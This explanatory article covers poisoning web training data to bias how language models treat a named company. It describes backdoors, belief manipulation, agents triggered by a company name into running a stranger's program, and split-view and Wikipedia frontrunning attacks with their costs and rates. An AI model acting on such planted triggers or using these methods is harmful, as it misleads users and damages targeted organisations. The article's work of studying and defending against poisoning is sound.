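# Poisoning web training data to change how AI models treat a named organisation

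## What it means to poison training data about a named organisation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, most of it copied from the public web. Developers did not commission that text and cannot read it all. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or fill a website with whatever they like, and a model may later learn from it. Data poisoning means planting such text to change the model.

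Entity-targeted poisoning means planting training data so that a model behaves differently when a particular company, product or person is involved. A text written for that purpose is a poison document. The change can favour the entity or harm it, so a firm that plants praise of its own products is poisoning training data, as is one that plants complaints about a rival's. Terms vary somewhat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change a model's behaviour on particular queries and "backdoor poisoning" for attacks that hide a behaviour until the model receives a special input. Poisoning about a named organisation can take either form.

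Several groups could have a motive. Companies have a financial interest in chatbots that recommend their products, as Zhang and colleagues note, and therefore also in chatbots that steer customers away from a competitor. States may want to shift public opinion. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing a network of pro-Russian websites from a multilingual model's training data, citing investigators who thought the network existed mainly to flood such data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adds troll farms, which already mass-produce false content and can now use language models to write more of it with little effort. An activist group might want a chatbot to repeat its case against a company, and a fraudster might want one to recommend a worthless product. Whether any of them could succeed depends on what happens to a web page between its publication and the end of the model's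 training.

### From web page to model

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, first has to copy the page. Some developers run their own crawlers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, operates GPTBot, which collects pages that may go into training. Many training corpora (a corpus is the text a model learns from) start instead from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and 100% in two others. Common Crawl keeps each page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run, so the archive omits text that scripts load later.

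Extraction software then discards menus, navigation and other boilerplate and keeps the plain text. Next, filters remove duplicates, pages from blocklisted addresses, documents that are too short or too repetitive, text in unwanted languages, and anything that scores badly on an automatic measure of quality. Together, these steps are known as curation. A well-written falsehood can pass a quality filter. Graf and colleagues observe that the filters judge whole documents and were designed to remove poor text rather than to detect deliberate manipulation.

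The remaining data is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By then, anything the model learned from a page is spread through its weights, so deleting the page does not remove it.

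A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot or an agent (a system that can run commands, edit files and use other software). Developers train the model on examples of good responses, then reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The data are smaller and more controlled than in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as usually private and safe, so it assumes that an outside attacker has access only to pretraining. That is a fair simplification, though NIST notes that some post-training methods deliberately gather data from many people, a few of whom could be hostile.

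In the last stage, deployment, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, safety filters and often access to the web. Later updates usually consist of further fine-tuning (more training on a small, specific dataset) and connections to databases of recent facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these updates keep a large model current without repeating the full pretraining. As a result, whatever the model learned in pretraining may remain through several updates.

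### Three things an attacker might want

Take an invented kettle maker called Tarnbrook.

An attacker may want the model to make biased statements. For example, when a shopper asks which of two kettles will last longer, the poisoned model recommends the one from Tarnbrook's rival, whatever the facts are. The bias can also be much subtler. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built systems that summarise news articles normally but give the summary a chosen slant when the article mentions a certain name. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a slanted one can still be fluent and on topic, and a reader who sees only that summary has nothing to compare it with.

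An attacker might also want the model to give useless answers about an organisation, which researchers call denial of service. A customer who asks how to descale a Tarnbrook kettle would receive random characters, while questions about every other brand would get sensible replies. One of the aims Graf and colleagues consider is making a model respond to certain phrases with nonsense, so that users cannot get help on those topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more sympathetic use, in which publishers put a special string on their pages to stop chatbots from reusing their work. The weakness of denial of service as an attack on a company is that customers would notice it quickly.

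The most serious aim is to make an agent take a harmful action. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to sort the invoices in a folder named "Tarnbrook", and the agent sorts them but also opens the calculator. This does no damage, but an agent that runs one unrequested command could run a worse one. Hu and colleagues tested a dangerous version in which a company's name in a file path led the agent to download and run a stranger's program. This aim requires an agent with permission to act on a machine, whereas the other two need only a chatbot that writes text.

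### Backdoors, beliefs and names

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which can be a word, name or pattern. The classic trigger is something rare, such as a string of symbols that no normal document contains. Without the trigger the model behaves as usual, which makes a backdoor hard to find. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. When they left the trigger out of their prompts, they could not distinguish the output of these models from that of clean ones on the measure they used.

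Belief manipulation changes what the model says about a subject for every user who raises it, with no need for a special trigger string. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that always calls one brand of printer superior to another. The attacker does not have to do anything when a user asks the question, and the people affected are ordinary customers with no reason to suspect anything.

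An organisation's name can play a part in both belief manipulation and backdoors, which causes some confusion. A question about Tarnbrook's kettles has to identify the company somehow, so even plain belief manipulation tends to show up when the name appears. If the model now gives a different account of the kettles, that is belief manipulation, whereas if the name triggers something unrelated to kettles, such as gibberish or a stray command, that is a backdoor. The slanted summariser is a borderline case. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov class it as a backdoor because the slant appears only when the name is present.

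Names make unusual triggers for two reasons, and each of them cuts both ways.

Organisations' names already occur in clean text. A rare string occurs only in the poison documents, so no other document contradicts the association that the attacker is trying to teach. A well-known company appears in news stories, reviews and court filings where nothing strange follows, and this ordinary text should dilute the poison. The protection should be weaker for a new product or an obscure firm. Experiments have not settled the point. Hu and colleagues found file paths containing a company's name far more effective than a rare string, but such paths are much less common on the web than the name by itself, and the rare string was tested under harder conditions, inside material attached to an unrelated task. Common names also make defence harder, because a developer can delete every document containing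 a rare string and lose nothing, while deleting every document that mentions a company would leave the model with no knowledge of it.

Ordinary users also supply the name themselves. An attacker who uses a rare trigger must still get it in front of the poisoned model, for example by planting it on a page that an agent will read. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted in 2021 that a name removes this step, because their summariser reacts to any article that mentions the name, including articles the attacker has never touched. (Their attacker could interfere with the training process or supply a doctored model, which is more access than someone posting on the web has.) But using a name also makes the attack easier to discover, because customers, journalists and the company's own staff will all set off the behaviour, and the company knows which word to test.

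### Learned in training or looked up on the spot

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim even if its training data hasn't been poisoned. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and draw on the pages they find. This is called retrieval, and it differs from training in nearly every way that matters to an attacker or a victim. NIST distinguishes control over training data from control over the documents or web pages that a model reads when someone uses it. Developers also separate the two. OpenAI runs a search crawler apart from its training crawler, GPTBot, and Anthropic uses a crawler named Claude-SearchBot to improve search results.

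Planted web pages can reach a chatbot's answers quickly through retrieval. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a single page on each of 56 made-up claims, then asked three web-searching chatbots about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers. Pages on a long-established site were in the search index within two days. The conditions were favourable because the researchers chose data voids, topics on which the web offered little or nothing else. A large company with thousands of pages about it is harder to target this way, unless someone invents a term or a rumour that none of those pages address.

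This kind of influence is also reversible. Once a page is gone from both the web and the search index, a chatbot can no longer find it through search to cite or use it.

Influence through training is slower and far less certain. The page has to be online when a crawler visits, the copy has to get through curation, and the developer then needs months to train and release a model. The attacker may never learn whether the attempt worked. If it did, removing the page does not change the model already trained on it. The effect can last until a newly pretrained model replaces the old one, and it could return in the new model if its training data includes the same archived copy.

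News reports often merge the poisoning of training data with the planting of false stories that chatbots find through web search, and research papers sometimes place the evidence for the two side by side. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, describes a pro-Russian network's aim of flooding training data, then cites an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. The audit shows that the stories reached users, but it can't by itself show whether the chatbots learned them in training or had just looked them up. Alyukov and colleagues, whose study Guerra and colleagues cite, attributed the presence of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids (topics with few reliable sources) rather than to a flooded web. Asking the same models the same questions with web access switched off would be a simple way to start separating the explanations.

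### The chain of questions

For planted text to change a finished model, an attacker needs a favourable answer to five questions, in order.

1. **Can the attacker place the text?** Anyone can publish on a site of their own. Putting text on other people's pages depends on what those sites allow, and their owners can require a login or remove it.
2. **Does a crawler collect it?** The crawler has to visit the page while the text is there, and the extraction software has to keep that part of the page. The attacker controls neither.
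3. **Does it survive filtering?** The answer differs between developers, and the largest ones disclose little about how they prepare their data.
4. **Does it change the model?** A few documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens may leave no trace, or they may be enough. The answer depends on the behaviour the attacker wants as well as on the quantity of poison.
5. **Does the change survive post-training?** Clean examples may overwrite it. Zhang and colleagues could still measure the effect of three of their four attacks after post-training. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests, did not measurably persist.

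Graf and colleagues turn the first three questions into a calculation. The chance that planted text ends up in the final corpus, its inclusion probability, is a product:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, if placed) × P(not filtered, if captured)

Because the terms multiply, one very small factor makes the overall chance small, and a site owner, an archive or a developer can each reduce it independently. For text in public comment sections, the estimate is about 0.13% of crawled pages. At those odds, an attacker has to try a great many pages, and the repetition gives moderators and filters more to detect.

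Researchers usually study the last two questions separately. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues inserted poison documents directly into a corpus and trained models on it, so their success rates apply to an attacker who has already got past the first three questions. Graf and colleagues worked on both halves, but in separate experiments. They simulated placing comments on stored copies of web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and then trained models on amounts of poison they had fixed in advance.

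## What two decades of search spam showed about manipulating a name online

Since the early 2000s, people have planted links and pages to change what search engines show about politicians, retailers and rival firms, and search companies have responded with filters, penalties and published rules. Most of these spammers could put text on the open web, which is the same access an outsider would have when trying to poison training data. Search spam therefore provides the longest available record of what such people try and which defences work.

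Much of the early manipulation relied on links. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. As Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen explain in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), the score r(p) of a page p, in a web of N pages, is

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × 1/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links leaving q, and α is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to, and every page also receives a small fixed amount. Search engines also used a link's clickable words, called anchor text, as a clue to the subject of the linked page. Anyone with a website could therefore affect both the score and the apparent subject of somebody else's page by linking to it.

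### Google bombs

In the mid-2000s, US President George W. Bush's web page ranked in Google for "miserable failure", even though the phrase didn't appear on the page. The blog post *Click Here for Googlebombs* (2007) explains that the page ranked because enough other sites had linked to it with that phrase as their anchor text.

Google published a countermeasure in January 2007. In *A quick word about Googlebombs*, Moulton and Carattini (2007) described a Google bomb as a prank that makes someone else's site rank for an obscure or meaningless query. They explained that bombs very rarely worked on common queries, because part of the trick was that the phrase had no relevant results. Web-searching chatbots have the same weakness. The pages that Guerra and colleagues planted did well on subjects about which the web offered little else.

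The change was small, as there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs. Google had not treated the pranks as urgent because they normally involved obscure phrases, but it acted because more and more people took the results for its own opinion. Its engineers preferred an algorithm to editing results by hand, partly because an algorithm could catch bombs in many languages. After the change, a search for a bombed phrase typically returned articles about the prank. The planted links stayed on the web, and Google changed only how much they counted in its rankings.

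The fix was incomplete. Three months later, the comedian Stephen Colbert ranked for "greatest living American", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Should Google Handle Google Bombs?* (2007). Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, later wrote that when the company reran its detector in December 2008, the detector did not flag the word "failure". He explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that the detector's results can change because the web's links and Google's crawling change over time. A search engine can cope with this because it can rerun the detector and correct the results.

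### Bought links and comment spam

Businesses also had a reason to manipulate search results, because higher rankings could bring in customers. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the American retailer J.C. Penney had spent the holiday season at or near the top of Google's results for searches as broad as "dresses" and "bedding". Thousands of links on unrelated websites pointed to its pages, and someone had evidently paid for many of them. The retailer denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants. Google manually demoted the site, which fell from first place to 71st for one luggage search in about two hours. A buyer with enough money could evidently manipulate results for common searches, even if pranksters could not.

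Other spammers avoided paying by posting their links in blog comments. Google responded with an attribute called nofollow, which it announced in *Preventing comment spam* (2005). Blog software attaches it to any link that a visitor posts, and Google then gives that link no credit in its rankings. The makers of WordPress, LiveJournal and other blogging tools supported the scheme, as did the rival search engines MSN Search and Yahoo. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed it as a way to make comment spam less worthwhile (*rel="nofollow"*, 2005), but relayed another blogger's prediction that spammers would continue anyway, hoping to find an unprotected site.

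That prediction was right. By 2019, most comments on Google's own blog for website owners were off-topic or plain spam, according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*. The attribute has a more basic limitation for training data, because it removes the value of the link but leaves the words of the comment on the page. Language models learn from those words, so a planted comment can still reach a training corpus, though rarely.

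### Spreading trust from a few good sites

TrustRank, a method Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A human expert picks a small set of reputable sites, called seeds, and trust spreads outwards along their links. Each site divides its trust among the sites it links to, and the amount shrinks with every step away from the seeds. The calculation is the same as PageRank's, except that the fixed amount PageRank gives to every page goes only to the seeds.

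The researchers tested the method on 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, an early search engine. One of them examined 1,250 candidates and accepted 178 as seeds, each with a clearly identifiable owner such as a government body, university or company. The same researcher then judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable and 135 were spam. The team sorted the sites into 20 groups by score. The five most trusted groups contained almost no spam, whereas under ordinary PageRank nearly a fifth of the second-highest group was spam. The only judge had helped to invent the method and could have been biased, as the paper acknowledges, but the difference between the two rankings is large.

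TrustRank had two gaps that matter for training data. First, a reputable but unmoderated message board passes trust on to whatever its visitors link to. Second, more than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this critical, because such sites rank low in search results anyway. That reasoning does not carry over to a training corpus, because once an obscure page has passed the filters, the model trains on it much as on any other, unless the developer gives more weight to reputable sources.

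### Making a rival look like a spammer

Penalties for link spam created an opportunity for sabotage. If Google demotes sites that seem to buy links, a business can aim conspicuous junk links at a competitor's site and hope that Google blames the competitor. This tactic became known as negative SEO, after search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of adjusting a site so that it ranks higher. The US Small Business Administration's *How to Protect Your Small Business from a Negative SEO Attack* describes one version, in which thousands of links arrive from networks of gibberish sites.

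It is unclear how often attempts to lower a competitor's search ranking work. *The saboteurs of search*, a Forbes article (Greenberg, 2007), profiled a consultant who sold rankings and occasionally worked against a client's competitors. In its guidelines at the time, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google told site owners that competitors could do "almost nothing" to harm their ranking. Cutts was more guarded, telling Forbes, in a reply repeated in Search Engine Land's *Negative SEO*, "I won't go out on a limb and say it's impossible."

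In 2012 Google released a disavow tool, which lets site owners ask Google to ignore links to their sites. Google presented it mainly as help for people who had hired a bad search engine optimiser, but added that anyone worried about sabotage could use it too. Google's John Mueller has since dismissed both the agencies that sell such attacks and those that sell protection from them as "just making stuff up", Search Engine Journal reported. None of these statements measures the problem, which Google has an interest in playing down and the agencies have an interest in exaggerating.

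A threat can be profitable even if the attack behind it would fail. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Disavows Negative SEO Again* (2022) describes extortion emails that demand payment for removing harmful links. Google advises ignoring them. Google's *Disavow links to your site* says most site owners will never need the disavow tool, because Google can usually judge which links to trust. Ignoring a bad link is also safer than punishing the site it points to, because it gives a saboteur no penalty to trigger. Similarly, an AI developer who discards one suspicious training document about Tarnbrook, the invented kettle maker, does the company little harm, but discarding everything written about it would help the attacker.

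The best-documented attack on a named firm relied on text, and Courthouse News identifies the target as Generational Equity, a mergers-and-acquisitions firm in Dallas. The firm had hired William Stanley in 2009 for search optimisation and reputation management. In 2013 and 2014 he threatened to ruin its reputation online, falsely claiming that it owed him about $30,000. The threat was credible because his skills made anything he posted rank high in search engines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to pay $174,888 to a dozen victims, according to MediaPost's *SEO Exec Sentenced To 37 Months In Federal Prison*. He then attacked the firm again with false comments and reviews. In June 2018 a second judge sentenced him to 97 months and ordered him to pay $5,605,226 in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's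 *Previously Convicted Black Hat Search Engine Optimizer Sentenced*.

This is the closest precedent from search for manipulating beliefs about a company. The damaging material was false text that any visitor could read, so the firm could find it and show it to the FBI. A company harmed by poisoned training data may see only a chatbot's odd answers, with no sign of who wrote the data or where it was posted.

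### Cheap pages, disguised pages and borrowed reputations

Content farms manipulated rankings through volume, producing articles to match popular searches. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) gives eHow as an example. Google responded with a change, later known as Panda, that noticeably altered the results for 11.8% of queries. It lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or offered readers little, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google compared the result with data from a browser tool that let people block sites they disliked, and found that the change dealt with 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites.

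A second change, Penguin, followed in April 2012 and targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing (cramming a page with search terms). It affected about 3.1% of English queries enough that an ordinary user might notice, compared with 5% of Polish queries, where spam was more common. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google withheld the specific signals to avoid teaching people how to get around them. Developers who filter training data face a similar choice, because publishing their filters lets outsiders check them but also shows attackers what to expect.

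Cloaking means showing a crawler one page and human visitors another. Google gives the example of a site that presents travel pages to search engines and discount drugs to people. Hackers also use cloaking to hide their changes from a hacked site's owner. Google forbids the practice and looks for violations of its spam rules with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Cloaking also complicates investigations of training data. Investigators need to examine the copy the crawler stored, because opening the page in a browser may not show the same text.

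Spammers can also buy a reputation by registering a web address that its owner has let lapse and profiting from the trust the old site had earned. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives the example of a former medical site that a new owner fills with casino pages. Google banned the practice when its main purpose is to manipulate rankings. Lapsed addresses raise a different problem when an existing dataset still points to them. In the same announcement, Google banned "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An older rule had covered automatically generated text, but Google could no longer always tell whether poor pages came from software, people or a mixture, so the new rule applies to all of them.

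Google's third new spam policy of 2024 dealt with outsiders who publish on a trusted site to exploit its reputation, for example by placing a page about casinos on a medical site. Publishers complained about the policy, and European regulators looked into it. Manual demotions under the policy stopped affecting what people in the European Economic Area see on 30 August 2026, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* gives the commercial background. Regulation may therefore limit when a search engine can demote a page, even if it has the technical means to do so.

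### Rules for AI answers

Spammers already try to manipulate AI-generated search results. By May 2025, search specialists had noticed that companies were publishing articles that ranked themselves "the best" in their field, and that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, were repeating the claim. PPC Land reports that this worked even when the companies published the articles on their own websites. In May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine. Its *Latest documentation updates* describe the change as a clarification that the existing rules apply to all of Google Search.

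On 15 May, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners that explains why the old defences should still work for AI features. These features look up pages through the ordinary ranking systems, so a page that those systems demote is less likely to influence an answer. In the guide, Google also advises against arranging fake mentions of a brand across the web, which it says "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google has since compared bought mentions to paid links, which its systems detect and ignore. The self-promoting lists of 2025 show that such systems can fail, and Google has not published figures on how often they do now.

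These rules govern live answers in one company's search engine. A site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results. Neither penalty removes anything a model has already learned or applies to another developer that has copied the page.

### Whether training data will see the same arms race

Two decades of search spam give some reason to predict an arms race in training data, with attackers and developers adapting to each other indefinitely. The best argument for this prediction is that no defence stopped search spam for good. Comment spam continued after nofollow was introduced, saboteurs could exploit link penalties, and the rule on automatic text became inadequate once human and machine writing were mixed. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) observed that no universal method could detect every kind of spam at once, and Google is still adding rules. In April 2026 it banned sites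 from interfering with a browser's back button (*Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"*, 2026). The commercial motive for search spam also applies to poisoning training data.

Search spammers improved because they could see their results. They could change a page, check its ranking within days, and keep whatever worked. Someone who plants training data may wait months for a new model, and if its answers change, they cannot easily tell whether their text was responsible or which page mattered. With so little feedback, they would find it hard to adapt to AI developers' defences the way spammers adapted to those of search engines.

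Another difference is that a higher search ranking brings visitors and sales almost at once, while a poisoned model pays late, if at all. A business that wants favourable chatbot answers can get them sooner by manipulating the pages that chatbots look up, where the skills of search spam still apply and the results are visible. Most commercial effort is therefore likely to go there. Training data is a more plausible target for someone with patience and little need to measure the return, such as a state running a long propaganda campaign.

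Google re-ranks pages continually and could push J.C. Penney down its results in an evening, whereas a developer who discovers poisoned data after training has a model that keeps what it learned. Before training, though, the developer is better placed than a search engine. The collected text no longer changes, so there is time to examine it, and no single page is indispensable, so a doubtful site can be left out with little loss. A search engine that hides a site has to deal with its owner, and Google now offers reconsideration requests and, for eligible sites, mediation.

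The history is good evidence that people will try to manipulate what AI systems tell users about companies, but weaker evidence that they will do it through training. It also suggests that manipulation could reach training data unintentionally, because pages written to influence live AI answers sit on the public web, where training crawlers can copy them. A self-promoting list meant for this month's search results could end up in the training data for next year's model even if its author never considered that, and the filters would still have to deal with it.

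## Altering pages that a dataset already points to or is about to copy

People who publish text to change a model usually cannot know whether a crawler will collect it. Two kinds of dataset remove much of that uncertainty. Some are public lists of web addresses, so anyone can see what later users will download. Others are copies of web pages that an organisation makes on a public schedule, so an outsider knows roughly when a page will be copied. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker with little money and no inside help could have exploited both.

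Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini and colleagues, from Google, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence, investigated whether an attacker could get altered data into a training set. They revised their paper for a security conference in 2024, and later work on poisoning web data builds on its results.

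### Datasets that are lists of addresses

The datasets behind image models can be too large to distribute. LAION-5B contains five billion captioned pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing other people's pictures also raises privacy and copyright problems. Maintainers therefore publish an index that lists each picture's web address with a caption or label. Researchers who want the dataset run a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

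Years can pass between the maintainer compiling the index and somebody using it. In the meantime, a site's owner may stop paying for its domain name, the part of a web address that owners rent by the year. Anyone can then register the name and control what the old addresses return. Spammers buy lapsed names for the reputation attached to them, whereas a poisoner would buy them because a dataset still lists them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

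Everyone who downloads that part of the dataset while the attacker holds the domain receives the attacker's version, so the attacker doesn't have to guess when a download will happen. People who saved a copy before the purchase are unaffected.

The researchers examined ten datasets. PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face contain faces, mostly of celebrities, and the other seven pair images with captions taken from web pages: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, COYO-700M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. In May and August 2022, the team looked up every domain from two data centres and counted it as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains had hosted 0.29% of the images in the largest LAION dataset and 6.48% of those in PubFig, which dates from 2010. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones had some too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought expired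 domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images. Compiling it had taken nearly a year, and some owners had let their domains expire in that time.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. Earlier experiments had manipulated image models by poisoning that share of the data or less.

### Who would have received the altered pictures

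An expired domain can do damage only if people still download the dataset that points to it. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that had hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random, and logged the requests they received. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers unrelated to the datasets.

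The team counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on the team's domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests there were for listed pictures. For CC-3M, 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that visited each month met both conditions. Across all the datasets, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker holding the same domains could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because this method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

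People used the billion-picture lists to build smaller collections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and rarely downloaded the full lists. A bad entry in a large list could therefore end up in datasets with other names.

Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data. Their servers returned "not found" for every image request, and they offered to return the domains to any previous owner who asked. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

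### A thousand swapped pictures

The team tested whether altered pictures would affect a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, by training one on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ordinary labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 entries in that copy whose captions contained the word and replaced every picture with the same unrelated one. They used only entries on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

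After training, the model gave the unrelated picture the false label for six of the ten words. A thousand pictures are 0.00025% of the dataset. The team also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, class harmless pictures as obscene. This worked for about 90% of the ten pictures they chose.

The rates are rough because they are based on only ten targets. Training such a model is expensive, so the team put all twenty attacks into one training run. Each attack used 1,000 pictures, but the model was trained on up to 20,000 altered entries in total.

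Captions limit what an attacker could do to a named organisation because they are stored in the published index. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can change its pictures but not the captions paired with them. Carlini and colleagues therefore had to choose labels that already appeared in at least 1,000 captions for pictures on cheap expired domains. Someone who wanted to link wrong pictures to Tarnbrook, the invented kettle maker, would need existing captions that name the firm and belong to pictures on abandoned sites. A small manufacturer is unlikely to have many. A global brand may have plenty, but it will also have far more captions whose pictures the attacker cannot change. The team did not test company names, so it is unknown which of these two effects would matter more.

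A swapped picture also could not teach a chatbot a claim, such as that Tarnbrook's kettles catch fire, though it might teach an image model to confuse a company's products with something else.

Text corpora are mostly safe from this attack. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a developer who downloads an old crawl gets the text as it was on the day of the crawl, even if the site has since changed owners. Text is more vulnerable earlier, when the pages are being copied.

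### Checking that a file has not changed

Split-view poisoning has an exact remedy. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file, even to one pixel, produces a different code. The maintainer computes the hash h of every picture while compiling the index and publishes it beside the address. The user's program computes the hash of whatever it downloads, H(x′), and throws the file away unless

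H(x′) = h

A person who buys the domain later gains nothing. The check cannot help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer hashed it, and it relies on the maintainer being honest.

A strict hash check would also discard a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of CC-3M with a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded over 60% of the surviving pictures. Nearly all of these were harmless. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode pictures, and when the team searched the dataset for malicious changes, the closest thing to an attack was one domain whose new owner served advertisements.

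Perceptual hashes are less strict, because pictures that look alike get similar codes. An attacker can therefore adjust a poisoned picture until its code matches the original's. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which help detect ordinary changes but do not stop a deliberate attack.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found. By the time of the revised paper, maintainers had added hashes of the pictures to six of the datasets, as the following figures show.

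| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Hashes of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Yes, before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Yes, before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | No |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Perceptual only |
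| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added after the warning |

Publishing hashes protects only the people who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study but no official download program, and of the six most popular unofficial ones for each dataset, only one checked them. The larger datasets are easier to protect because a single free tool, img2dataset, made about three quarters of the requests to Carlini and colleagues' domains. The team added an optional hash check to it. The makers of LAION-400M also left hash checking optional, since many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

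After the paper first appeared, other groups repeated the mistake of releasing datasets without hashes, with MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC.

The conference reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new kind of flaw. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. The reviewers' objection about novelty was fair, but it makes little difference to anyone downloading one of these datasets. The CC-3M figures also show why maintainers don't add the checks, which would make them lose most of their data.

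### Edits that outlive their correction

Wikipedia is a harder target than an abandoned website. Anyone can edit it, but volunteers and automated tools undo bad changes. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edits to the English edition and found that about half of all reversions came within five minutes, though much slower ones raised the average to two and a half hours. If an attacker vandalised a company's article at a random moment, the edit would probably be reverted before any dataset copied it.

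Developers normally train on complete copies of Wikipedia, known as dumps, rather than on the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the site and releases dumps at regular intervals instead. A dump keeps each article as it stood when the copying program reached it. If an editor undoes vandalism ten minutes later, the dump and every dataset built from it still contain the vandalised version.

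Frontrunning poisoning means changing a page just before a program copies it for a dataset, so that the program copies the bad version before moderators correct it. The attacker needs only brief control of the page and some idea of when the copy will happen. The copying schedule was public and regular enough for an attacker to predict the time roughly.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in one copy of the English Wikipedia. They used past data on the copying process and the speed of past reversions to calculate how often a malicious edit would still have been in place when the copy was taken. They made no edits themselves, because doing so would have harmed the people they were trying to warn.

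The 6.5% is best read as a measure of how exposed the process was. The researchers assumed that an attacker tries to alter every article on Wikipedia once and that nobody stops them. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans the internet addresses of vandals, and the researchers say that these obstacles would probably keep an attacker well below the estimate. They also set one quantity in the calculation in hindsight. Where the data were vague, however, they made cautious assumptions that lower the estimate. For instance, they identified reversions by certain words in editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it, which makes moderators look faster than they are.

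The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and got estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, mainly because copying a smaller encyclopedia is a more regular process. Some of the lowest figures may be too low, because the method gives poor estimates for editions with few edits. The researchers again doubted that an attacker could reach such rates. They were more concerned that models for these languages rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Google trained an early multilingual version of its BERT model entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

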